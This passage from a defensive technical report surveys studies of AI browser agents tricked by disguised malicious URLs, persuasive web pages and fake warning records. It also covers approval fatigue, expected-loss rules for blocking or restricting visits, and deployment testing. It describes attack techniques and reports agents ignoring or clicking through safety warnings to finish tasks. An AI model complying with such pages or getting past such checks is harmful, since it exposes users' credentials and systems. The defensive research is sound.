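These routes would matter little if models could recognise unsafe addresses unaided. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MalURLBench* with 61,845 disguised URLs. They took malicious websites from public lists and added reassuring text to the parts of the address an attacker can choose freely. One disguise puts a sentence such as `this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service` in the path or query. Another puts a famous name in front of the real domain, as in `www.google.com.www.` followed by the attacker's domain.

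The researchers gave 12 models short messages that recommended a malicious link as a helpful or official page. They wrote one message for each of ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or looking for a job. Individual models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links, averaged over the ten situations. Praising the site worked better (71.5%) than imitating a well-known domain (60.9%). The models accepted the most links for weather sites (82.9%) and fewer for food delivery and parcels, perhaps because those tasks involve payments and addresses.

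Several features of the test make these figures hard to apply to real agents. Kong and colleagues say they told the agents to notice possible attacks, but in their prompt they requested a risk rating based on a personality model and a police interrogation technique, which have little to do with web addresses. A plain instruction to find the registered domain and distrust the rest of the address might have worked better.

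When a tested model accepted 10% or fewer of the links in one of the ten situations, the researchers had another model rewrite the disguises for up to ten rounds to improve the attack. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest final score, 32.9%, but its scores averaged only about 14% before this step. The final score is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, while a careless attacker's results would be closer to 14%.

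The researchers scored each model only on its written verdict, because the agent did not open the links. In a separate trial, they gave three disguised sites to Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, and it opened all three. They report no results for safe links, so it is unclear how often the more cautious models would also have rejected them.

Kong and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and none from 2026. They found that larger models accepted fewer malicious links, but this pattern is based on six models and has exceptions. DeepSeek-Chat accepted about 85%, compared with 51% for the much smaller Mistral-7B. These results can't be used to predict how current models would behave.

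The test is still useful for comparing a model's judgement with a lookup. Every site came from a public list of malicious sites, and the disguises left the registered domain unchanged, so a gate that checked registered domains against the same lists would have caught all of them, however persuasive the rest of the address was. This is partly because the test used only sites that were already listed. Some of them were also legitimate sites that attackers had broken into, and blocking the whole domain would do harm. Even so, it makes little sense to rely on a model's reading of the URL when a site is already on record.

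### URLGuard

Kong and colleagues also built a filter called URLGuard, which checks each URL before the agent receives it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, one of the weakest models in the test, on 280 labelled examples, half of them malicious. All the malicious examples used disguises for the shopping situation, so they tested URLGuard on the other nine situations.

The filter lowered the acceptance rate for malicious links by an average of 81 percentage points. It accepted 14% or fewer of them in seven of the nine situations, and almost none in four of those seven. It was much weaker on music and weather, where it accepted 61% and 70%.

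This is a large gain from very little training. It may mostly show that the model learned the style of the disguises, since an address containing a sentence that praises the link is unusual and easy to recognise. An attacker could use a short, ordinary address instead. The missing test on safe links matters even more here, because a filter that rejected every URL would have scored perfectly. Until somebody measures how often it blocks safe links, an operator could use a filter like URLGuard to choose which links to look up, but should not let it block them on its own.

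### A test on newer models

1Password, which sells a password manager, published a benchmark called SCAM that covers more of an agent's work. The agent receives a routine office task, such as dealing with email, in a test environment that contains a threat, such as a phishing link. Recordings on the project's site include one of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, working with a shared document that links to a page for stealing passwords.

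Without special instructions, the models' safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. Every model made at least one critical error, which 1Password defines as an action that, outside the test, would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports that some models can identify phishing pages almost perfectly when asked, but still carry out the scam when working as agents.

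This suggests that MalURLBench could understate the danger, because its models only had to rate a link's risk, while a working agent has a task to finish and nobody asks it about the link. But an agent may also judge a link better than those models did, because it can open the page and find other evidence.

1Password then gave each model a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats before acting. Every model improved, and total critical errors fell from 65 to 2. This is the best result for written advice in any of these tests, but 1Password wrote both the document and the benchmark, so the advice may fit these threats unusually well. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that agents handle passwords badly without help.

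### What happens to a browser's own warnings

Chrome and Firefox already cover a page with a specific, full-screen warning if it is on the Safe Browsing list or if the certificate meant to prove the site's identity is invalid. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether these warnings still work when an agent operates the browser. They sent eight commercial agents to a harmless test page that Google keeps on its phishing list, and to sites with faulty certificates.

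| Agent | Phishing warning shown | Response to a self-signed certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Yes | Asked the user |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Refused to continue |
| ChatGPT Agent | No | The site did not load |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Refused to continue |
| Amazon Nova Act | No | Refused to continue |
| Google Project Mariner | No | Asked the user |
| Browserbase Director | No | Showed no warning and continued |
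| Browser Use | No | Saw the warning and continued |

Six of the eight agents showed no phishing warning. The other two showed only the warning from the ordinary browser they ran on. In a second version of the test, the agents found a link to the phishing page on another site, and seven clicked it.

The certificate column is better evidence of whether agents obey warnings. Six agents displayed the warning, and five either refused to continue or asked the user. The exception was Browser Use, where a Claude Sonnet model clicked through the warning to finish its task. One test page per agent is a very small sample, but the results suggest that agents often heed a specific warning shown at the moment it applies. For phishing, the main failure was that most of the agents never received the warning.

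A missing warning can also harm the user. Ukani and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a phishing link in an email and then asks the user to log in to the bank. The user may assume that the agent has checked the site. A person who clicked the link in their own browser would have seen the warning.

The tests date from 2025, and these products change quickly. Director, for instance, replaced a badly outdated browser between the researchers' test in September and their report in November. An operator should repeat the phishing test after every update by sending the agent to Google's test page, which takes a minute.

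### Social engineering and safety prompts

The altered installation page contains ordinary instructions that happen to be harmful, so it does not look like an attack on the model. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of deception, which they call AgentBait. They built 500 tasks in which web pages were designed to persuade an agent to do something unsafe, whether granting a permission, downloading a file, or giving away personal or financial details. The pages used five forms of persuasion, including urgency, promised rewards and forged identities.

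Five open-source agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o, ran the tasks. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average, and in 69.9% when the aim was a malicious download. Agents explicitly refused in only about a quarter of all runs. Many of the other unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent could not operate the page, so attacks might have succeeded more often against a more capable agent without better judgement.

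In one of their smaller experiments, which closely resembles the altered manual, the researchers added an unsafe request to the end of a course registration form. Agents complied in 55% of runs when the request stood alone, and in 78% when a sentence presented it as the next step in completing the registration. The instruction at `docs.example.com` to register the installation at `api.example.org` uses the same technique.

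Three of the five frameworks had safety instructions in their system prompts, which a model receives before any task. SeeAct's prompt, for example, allows the agent to stop if a step requires a dangerous operation. Attacks on these three succeeded in 69% of runs on average, against 65% for the two without them. The instructions clearly gave little protection, but the frameworks differ in many other ways, so the higher rate does not show that the instructions made attacks more likely to succeed.

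Wu and colleagues then added five defences to the same frameworks, which is a fairer comparison. They also ran 500 harmless tasks to measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary work.

| Defence | How it works | Relative fall in attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.7% |
| Safety-Prompt | Adds safety rules to the model's instructions | Smallest of the five | 81.4% |
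| Task-Specific | Adds a caution to the user's request | Less than AGrail | 77.6% |
| ATHENA | A model compares each action with safe and unsafe examples | Less than AGrail | 74.7% |
| AGrail | Checks each action against a generated safety list | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Supervisor | Checks each action against the task and known facts | 78.1% | 79.0% |

The safety prompt barely affected task time or completion, but it was the least effective defense. Supervisor, which the researchers designed, uses a model to decide which actions to allow. When a task begins, it determines which permissions the task needs and the most sensitive information it may involve. It then intercepts each action and blocks it if the action exceeds those limits or the page contradicts the agent's instructions. With Supervisor, tasks took 7.7% longer on average.

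Supervisor's lead is partly due to the test's design. Wu and colleagues defined the attacks as conflicting with both known facts and the user's goal, then built Supervisor to check for those two conflicts. Other kinds of attack might get past it more often. The ranking still supports the argument for enforcement, because the two most effective defences are among the three that check actions.

### General cautions and specific warnings

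Most of the advice in these experiments was general. One caution that Wu and colleagues added was "Be cautious about granting permissions that could compromise my privacy." With this advice, the model still has to work out which permissions are risky, on which pages, and whether the current case is one of them, whereas a contextual warning includes that information.

Wu and colleagues, Kong and colleagues and 1Password did not compare the two kinds of advice, so their results don't show how much a specific, dated warning would add. However, part of the AgentBait study tested something similar. In some tasks, the agent's instructions included a fact that contradicted the page, such as that the user's PayPal account was in good order when the page claimed that PayPal had frozen it. In some, the user's request also ruled out the unsafe action, for instance by forbidding downloads. The percentages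 show how often the attacks succeeded.

| | Request ruled out the action | Request did not mention the action |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions contradicted the page | 53.4% | 72.4% |
| Instructions did not contradict the page | 55.4% | 75.2% |

The contradicting fact lowered the success rate by only two or three percentage points. Each cell covers 500 runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance. Ruling out the action lowered the rate by about 20 points, although differences between the tasks may explain part of that drop.

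These facts were background information without a date or source, and the model had to notice the contradiction for itself. A record marked as a warning might have more effect. But the results suggest that a warning should state what the agent must not do, as well as that the page has changed. More than half of the attacks still succeeded against an explicit prohibition, which is a strong reason to have a gate enforce it as well.

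### Wording a warning for a model

The first agent's operator wrote the original warning for other organisations, and it includes a sentence of advice and some notes. The second agent's model needs a shorter version, which its own operator's software can build from the warning's fields:

```
status:             warning_found
applies_to:         requested_page
observed:           page_changed, asks_to_run_file, asks_to_call_endpoint
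not_tested:         running_file, calling_endpoint
last_seen:          2026-10-05T09:40:00Z
age_minutes:        120
visits:             1
expires:            2026-10-06T09:40:00Z
page_changed:       high confidence
file:               host files.example.org, harmful: moderate confidence
endpoint:           host api.example.org, harmful: low confidence
allowed:            read_page
forbidden:          run_file, call_endpoint
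enforced_by_gate:   yes
```

Every value in the record is a number, a date, a host name or a phrase from a fixed list. The record has no field for a reporter's comments, because a hostile reporter could fill it with instructions that the model might follow. If a reporter's software sends a phrase not on the list, the operator's software should leave it out and keep the original for a person to read.

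The host names are the only text in the record that an attacker still chooses. MalURLBench shows that a flattering sentence inside an address was enough to get many models to accept the address. The record therefore omits paths and queries, which offer the most room for such sentences. A host name can contain one too, so the software could replace any unusually long name with a label such as `file_1` and let the gate recognise the real address.

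The software calculates the warning's age because a model may not know the current time. The `status` field distinguishes a warning from `no_record` and `lookup_failed`, two situations that a model could confuse. The agent can see from the gate's entry that running the file again will also fail, which may prevent several more attempts.

The operator explains these codes once, in the system prompt. For example, `run_file` under `forbidden` could mean the agent must not run this file from any address, including a mirror. Because the explanation never changes, the operator can test it thoroughly before relying on it.

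The altered page could also contain a fake record, with a status of `withdrawn` and a note that the official maintainers have fixed the problem. Claiming to be official could help the fake succeed, since attack success fell by an average of 14.3% when Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from their forged-identity pages. The software should therefore deliver the real record separately from the page, and the system prompt should state that warnings never arrive in page text. A model may still confuse the real and fake records, but the gate takes its rules from the operator's own copy of the warning.

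With the record, the second agent can read the installation page for background, get the library from the maintainers' usual package registry, compare the hash with the published one, and tell its user why it departed from the manual. With only a gate, the agent would have had two requests refused and no explanation.

An operator can test whether the wording works by having the agent install the library from a copy of the altered page many times. The agent gets the record in some trials, a general caution in others and no advice in the rest. In every trial, the gate blocks the file and logs each attempt to run it. If agents try to run the file in 30% of trials with the general caution and 15% with the record, about 120 trials of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

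## Choosing whether to block, restrict or allow

According to the record shown to the second agent, it may read the installation page but must not run the file or call the endpoint. The reporter who gave this advice did not know what the agent has access to or how much it needs the page for its task. The agent's operator knows both and can choose among four responses.

| Response | What happens | On the installation page |
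|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent opens the destination with all its usual powers | It reads the page and may follow the instructions |
| Restricted visit | The agent opens the destination with reduced powers, for instance read-only and without credentials | It reads the page, but the gate refuses downloads and outgoing data |
| Ask a person | The software waits until somebody approves or refuses | The user sees the address and the warning |
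| Block | The gate refuses the request | The agent looks for the library elsewhere |

Google has designed a way to restrict what the agent in Chrome can do on some websites. According to SecurityWeek, a gate that never receives untrusted page content sorts websites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Google says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

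Asking a person works only if somebody is there to answer. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs unattended in its manual mode, "ask" in practice means "block", because the agent denies any call that needs approval unless the user has already set up a rule that permits it (Anthropic, *permission modes*).

A block doesn't have to end the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model checks risky actions in place of the user. If the model refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user. A mistaken refusal therefore usually requires only one retry.

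### A rule from expected loss

The expected loss of a response is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Let *p* be the probability that an unrestricted visit would cause harm. Suppose harm costs 1,000, losing a visit costs 10, and a restricted visit costs 2 in extra time and missing features but reduces any harm to 50. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. The expected losses are:

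**allow = 1,000*p***

**restrict = 2 + 50*p***

**block = 10**

Blocking has a loss of 10 whether or not the page is safe, because the agent can't use the page. Restricting is better than allowing when 1,000*p* exceeds 2 + 50*p*, which means *p* is above 2/950, or about 0.2%. Blocking is better than restricting when 2 + 50*p* exceeds 10, which means *p* is above 8/50, or 16%.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Restrict | Block | Best response |
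|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.05 | 10 | Allow |
| 1% | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | Restrict |
| 4% | 40 | 4 | 10 | Restrict |
| 16% | 160 | 10 | 10 | Restrict or block |
| 67% | 670 | 35.5 | 10 | Block |

For other costs, let *H* be the full harm from a malicious target, *h* the harm that remains if the visit is restricted, *r* the cost of restriction and *b* the cost of a lost visit. The operator should restrict the visit when the probability that the target is malicious is above *r*/(*H* − *h*), and block it when that probability is above (*b* − *r*)/*h*, provided the first threshold is lower than the second.

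Without the option to restrict a visit, the operator would have to block everything above 1%. The highest probability at which restriction is best is about 76 times the lowest, so a rough estimate of *p* is often enough. An operator who estimates *p* at 2% when it is really 6% still picks the right response.

The result depends more on how much is lost by restricting a visit. Many sites show nothing useful to a visitor who isn't logged in, and restricting a visit to one of these might mean a loss of 8. Restriction would then be best only between about 0.8% and 4%. Blocking also becomes more attractive when the agent can easily get the same information elsewhere. If a blocked visit then means a loss of only 3, blocking is best above 2%.

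Filters for people's email can have much higher thresholds. *APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool that explains phishing emails to users, gives an example of a "grey zone" from 60% to 95%, where the user sees the message with a warning. With *r* and *h* as above, a blocking threshold of 95% would imply a loss of almost 50 from blocking a genuine message. That may be reasonable for a personal email, but few of an agent's page visits are as hard to replace.

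### The altered page as evidence comes and goes

If 0.1% of pages on established documentation sites are unsafe, as assumed earlier, and every unrestricted visit to an unsafe page is harmful, the second agent should open the installation page without restrictions before any report. One report from the reporter in the Bayes example raises the probability that the page is unsafe to about 4%, which justifies a restricted visit. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 67%, and under the rule, the agent should then block the page.

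As time passes, it becomes more likely that the maintainers have repaired the page. Suppose maintainers repair half of all altered pages each day. With no new sighting, the 67% falls to 34% after one day and 17% after two. A restricted visit becomes the best response after just over two days, and full access after just over eight.

Blocking the page at 67% is consistent with the warning, which allows the agent to read it, because the two cases assume different residual harms. A figure of 50 suits an operator who knows only that something is wrong with the page. The warning identifies the file and the endpoint, so the gate can block only those two, and the residual harm might be 5. The total loss from reading the page under these restrictions is then at most 2 + 5 = 7, even if the page is certainly unsafe, so reading it this way is always better than blocking it.

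A call to the endpoint can't be restricted, because the service either receives the data or doesn't. The only options are to allow the call or block it, and blocking is justified when the probability of harm is above 10/1,000, or 1%. The reporter had low confidence that the endpoint was harmful, but even a 5% chance is well above that threshold.

### When the agent holds credentials

An agent logged in to its user's email or bank can do much more damage than one without credentials. In the table below, credentials raise the full harm from 1,000 to 10,000, while the full harm is only 100 for an agent on a disposable machine with no private data.

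| Agent | Full harm | Harm in a restricted visit | Restrict above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 50 | 0.2% | 16% |
| Holds credentials, but restricted visits remove them | 10,000 | 50 | 0.02% | 16% |
| Holds credentials and keeps them in restricted visits | 10,000 | 500 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| Disposable machine | 100 | 5 | 2% | Never |

Credentials lower the threshold for restriction by a factor of ten. The threshold for blocking does not change if the software removes them before a restricted visit, but if the agent stays logged in, the operator has to start blocking at 1.6%. For an agent with valuable accounts, separating credentials from browsing therefore helps more than slightly better warnings.

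Vardanyan proposes extending this separation to the whole design by replacing one agent that has access to everything with many specialised agents. An agent that researches people on LinkedIn could open LinkedIn and public search but could not reach the user's email. This fits the arithmetic well, but the user loses the convenience of a single agent that can handle any task.

### A list and a set of warnings compared

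The same costs can show what a blocklist and a feed of warnings are each good for. In an example with invented numbers, agents make 100,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. The blocklist catches 40 of the unsafe requests but also matches 10 safe ones. The warnings catch 80 but also flag 999 of the 99,900 safe requests, or 1%.

A match on the list is correct in 40 of 50 cases (80%), far above the 16% threshold, so the gate should block the request. A warning is correct in 80 of 1,079 cases (7.4%), which falls in the range for restriction. Warnings catch twice as many attacks but are correct less often, because safe requests outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

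| Policy | Unsafe requests with full access | Safe requests blocked | Safe requests restricted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Block on the list | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60,500 |
| Block on warnings | 20 | 999 | 0 | 30,790 |
| Restrict on warnings | 20 | 0 | 999 | 26,158 |
| Block on the list, restrict on warnings | 12 | 10 | 999 | 16,994 |

Blocking on warnings has a lower total loss than using the list alone, because harm adds so much to the loss here, but it is still a poor use of warnings. An agent that makes 50 requests per task would have at least one safe request blocked in about 39% of its tasks, compared with 0.5% for the list alone. Restriction removes 95% of the harm from the same 80 attacks and loses none of the 999 safe pages.

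The last row assumes that the list and the warnings miss attacks independently, so the warnings catch 80% of the 60 attacks missing from the list and 12 get past both. If the warnings already include everything on the list, 20 attacks get past both and the total loss is 24,578, only slightly less than with warnings alone. If each catches everything the other misses, no attack gets full access and the loss is 5,618. An operator choosing a second feed should therefore consider what it catches that the first one misses more than its total coverage.

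How often a warning is right also depends on where the link came from, as in the Bayes example. The same confidence score from a feed could justify blocking a link in unsolicited email but only restricting a page on a well-known site. The operator should therefore not use a single score threshold for all links.

### False alarms and warning fatigue

The calculation counts each of the 999 false alarms as a loss of only 2, which assumes that a false alarm doesn't affect how people treat the next warning. Warning fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many of them. The main field evidence on this comes from browsers.

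*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Users clicked through between 9% and 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser. They clicked through 33% of warnings about faulty certificates in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore almost all warnings, but in one of them more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue.

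The malware and phishing warnings came from Safe Browsing and were nearly always right, while a certificate warning often meant only that somebody had set up a server badly. It makes sense that people heeded the accurate warnings more. The gap between the two browsers is harder to interpret because Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned away from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

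A comparison within Chrome avoids this problem. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, which made up 56% of certificate warnings. They clicked through 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which made up 17.6%. They also clicked through the untrusted issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue and advised designers to estimate how many warnings a new system will produce before releasing it. Making warnings harder to dismiss seemed to help little, since Chrome users dismissed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox required one.

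*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Users had many reasons for continuing, which varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated, according to the abstract on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page. Reducing the number of warnings is therefore probably necessary, but it will not correct a user who misunderstands what a warning means.

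The accuracy of warnings also matters, and telling people about it may too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a 2021 experiment in which participants judged ten emails with the help of crowdsourced phishing warnings. The warning system's accuracy rate had more influence than the number or source of the reports, and it increased both correct detections and people's willingness to follow the warnings. A feed for agents could publish the share of its past warnings that were correct.

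People who tire of approving an agent's actions can switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases an automatic setting had approved the action. Some users had chosen that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because these reports cover only failures, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

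### How carefully people approve agents' requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous.

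Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was arguing for auto mode as its default. Its figures for this experiment don't include false blocks, so the 89% is hard to judge. The decline over a session is more persuasive because the same limitations applied to early and late prompts.

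Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that 113 people from outside the software industry were more cautious. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven, compared with 46% for participants who saw only the actions a model had escalated.

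A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category was not asked about it. The overreaching actions were mostly mild, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, so approving one was not always a mistake. Still, the rules gave less protection than one might have hoped, because people avoided deciding in advance.

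The expected-loss rule can also include asking a person to review the request. Suppose an interruption adds a loss of 1 and the reviewer never refuses a safe request. If the reviewer refuses 90% of unsafe requests, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 109*p*, and asking is the best response when *p* is between about 0.1% and 1.7%. If the reviewer refuses 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss is about 1 + 865*p*, and either allowing or restricting is always better than asking.

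Clearer permission prompts could raise the refusal rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that many prompts show a command but not what it would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains, and a prompt for `setup.sh` would be no clearer. The software could instead warn the user that the file's hash differs from the published one and that running it could expose the machine's saved passwords.

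Asking for a limited permission can also reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 users in which 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts and only three read them carefully. The system it proposes limits such a permission to, for example, one project folder or email addresses at one company. Users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as in the ordinary interface. For the installation task, the user could permit downloads only from the official package registry.

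However, the software should not infer such permissions from past clicks. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo the action and let the user reject a whole approach as well as a single step. If the user refuses `setup.sh` from one host, the agent should not have to ask again about a mirror.

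### Where a block should have no override

Leaking a secret to an attacker cannot be undone, and a payment or a deleted database may also be irreversible. If such a harm is assigned a loss of 1,000,000, blocking is better than allowing when the probability of harm is above one in 100,000. No feed can measure a probability that small, and the attacker will try to make the danger look even smaller, but a fixed rule avoids the need to estimate it.

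A fixed rule also resists persuasion. Under auto mode's "hard denies", the checking model is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally, and an organisation can add its own rules. Browsers have long worked in a similar way. Akhawe and Felt describe how a browser that is certain of an attack shows an error page with no button to continue, and offers the button only if the warning could be a false alarm.

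Hard blocks are limited to what code can recognise. Vardanyan's browser agent refuses to click anything labelled with a word such as "delete", "refund", "transfer" or "password" unless the user confirms. This check is quick and hard to get around by persuasion, but it would stop a harmless click on "Forgot password?" and miss a button marked "Remove account". Rules about destinations and data are easier to make exact. For example, a gate can search outgoing requests for the user's actual keys, although an attacker could evade the search by getting the agent to encode a key first.

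An operator has less need to block an action that they can make reversible. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check by the second model, because version control keeps the old copies. The same reasoning favours installing the library on a temporary machine, which the operator can discard if something goes wrong.

### Where a hard block gets in the way

Some people need access to unsafe content to investigate or repair it. A security researcher needs the malicious file to find out what it does. The maintainers of `docs.example.com` may send an agent to find out which instructions the attacker changed, and a shared block with no exceptions would stop that agent from reaching the page it has to repair. An incident response team investigating an infected machine may need to know what `api.example.org` returned.

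The loss rule handles these cases through the loss assigned to each outcome. If an incident response team assigns a loss of 500 to a lost visit instead of 10, the blocking threshold in the original example becomes 498/50, which is more than 100%, so blocking is never the best response. A restricted visit is still the best response, so the team should use a disposable machine with no credentials and control its network connections.

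Attackers will also claim to be researchers, so the operator should grant the exemption in the gate's settings, to a named agent, for particular destinations and with an end date. A model should not be able to grant it in response to a page or message describing the visit as an authorised investigation. For the same reason, the exemption should not cover the agents that handle the team's ordinary email.

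### Testing a deployment

An operator can seldom rely on tests the agent's developer has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found published safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety fields.

An operator can test the protections by giving the same tasks to agents with no protection, with the blocklist alone, with the warnings alone, and with both. Each trial runs in a fresh copy of the working environment with fake credentials. The operator counts harm when a fake credential leaves the environment, an unsafe file runs, or a forbidden endpoint receives a call. The unprotected trials are necessary because many attacks fail even without protection. If 60 of 100 attacks cause harm with no protection and 12 do with both, the protections have prevented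 80% of the harm. Crediting them with all 88 attacks that failed would overstate their effect, because 40 attacks also failed without protection.

The operator should report completed tasks alongside harm prevented, as Yan does, because a gate that refused everything would prevent all the harm. Tasks that contain an attack and ordinary tasks need separate figures. If the deployment requires human approval, the operator should also report the number of prompts and the time people spend on them.

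False blocks are easy to miss if a test's ordinary tasks contain nothing that resembles an attack. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests ways of asking users to approve an agent's actions, therefore includes harmless "near misses" and counts how many each approver refuses. For the altered manual, near misses could include the page for a different processor at `/install/linux-arm`, the maintainers' next release of the genuine installer, and a security article that links to the bad file. The test also needs many requests, because at the list's invented error rate of 10 in 99,900, 25,000 safe requests would produce only two or three false blocks.

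The same work found that an attacker who flooded the approver with requests always succeeded when the software did not limit the number of requests, and succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials when it did. The approvers were simulated, so these rates may not apply to people, but a deployment that relies on approval should include a flooding attempt in its tests.

Time to protection is the time between a destination becoming unsafe and the gate first acting on it. It includes the time for somebody to notice, for the feed to publish a warning, and for the gate to download and apply it. An operator can measure the later steps by putting up a harmless test page, submitting it to a private test feed, and having an agent request it every few minutes. The slowest cases deserve as much attention as the median, because one gate that has stopped updating can leave its agents exposed for days. An operator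 who replays old traffic needs to use the feed as it stood at the time of each request, because today's copy includes entries that arrived too late to help.

When testing a feed, operators must not use the feed itself to determine which destinations were unsafe. If they count a site as unsafe only because the feed lists it, the feed will seem to have perfect coverage. Reviewers should examine each destination without knowing whether the feed has flagged it, for example by running a file on an isolated machine or comparing its hash with the publisher's.

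Anthropic's comparison of real sessions shows how hard this is in practice. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But a model graded the sessions, and Anthropic looked only at those its own safety system had flagged, so both figures omit harm the system missed. People who approve actions by hand may also do different work from those who use auto mode.

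Checking a random sample of allowed requests will not find many misses either. With the list and the warnings together, 12 unsafe requests out of almost 99,000 got full access, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 89% of the time. The operator has to plant unsafe destinations and count how many get through. If the true catch rate is 80%, a test with 200 planted destinations would usually measure it to within about six percentage points.

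Some of the planted destinations should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the gate. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, withheld some of its synthetic attacks from Anthropic when it tested auto mode. It showed Anthropic some of the other attacks that had succeeded, waited for improvements, and then tested again with the withheld set. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The withheld set was needed to tell whether auto mode had become better at detecting attacks in general or only the ones Anthropic had seen.

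## Producing and sharing warnings: redaction, false reports and governance

Before the second agent could be warned about the altered installation page, the first agent's operator had to turn one visit into a record that was safe to publish, and somebody had to decide whether other organisations should trust that record. A mistake in either step does more damage than a mistake at one gate, because it reaches every subscriber to the feed.

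### From a visit to a shared record

Vasan and colleagues, whose review of 123 papers found little research on this stage, also surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations. They divide the work into four steps, which for the altered page would go like this:

1. **Extraction.** The operator picks the attacker's traces out of the agent's log. The log may contain dozens of addresses, including those of fonts, images and the operator's own servers. Only `files.example.org` and `api.example.org` are places for other agents to avoid.
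2. **Normalisation and enrichment.** The operator describes the attack in standard terms, usually from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then adds context, such as the date somebody registered `files.example.org`.
3. **Codification.** Despite its name, this step is mostly redaction. The operator removes whatever identifies its user or its own network.
4. **Distribution.** The operator converts the result into the format each sharing channel requires, such as STIX, and sends it.

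Each step corresponds to a difficulty that the practitioners reported.

| Difficulty | Practitioners |
|---|---|
| Keeping private information out of what they share | 17 of 18 |
| Finding the relevant events in noisy logs | 13 of 18 |
| Matching behaviour to standard techniques | 10 of 18 |
| Converting the result into different formats | 7 of 18 |

Fifteen of the 18 practitioners analyse logs with scripts and 13 do so by hand, while only three use language models. The sample is small, and respondents chose from prepared answers, although they could add their own. Still, all but one worried about exposing private information. An agent's log could increase that risk because it often includes the user's request.

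Structured records are also easier than prose to combine later. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026) argues that, despite many public threat reports, who attacks whom is poorly understood because there is a lack of structured datasets.

### Language models as analysts

A warning may take hours to leave the organization if people do this work by hand. Vasan and colleagues therefore tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, could do each step. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and replayed five real attacks on a test network. They used a few to tune their prompts and kept 45 sandbox reports and four attacks for the final test. Each model processed each input three times, and they counted an item only if it appeared in at least two runs.

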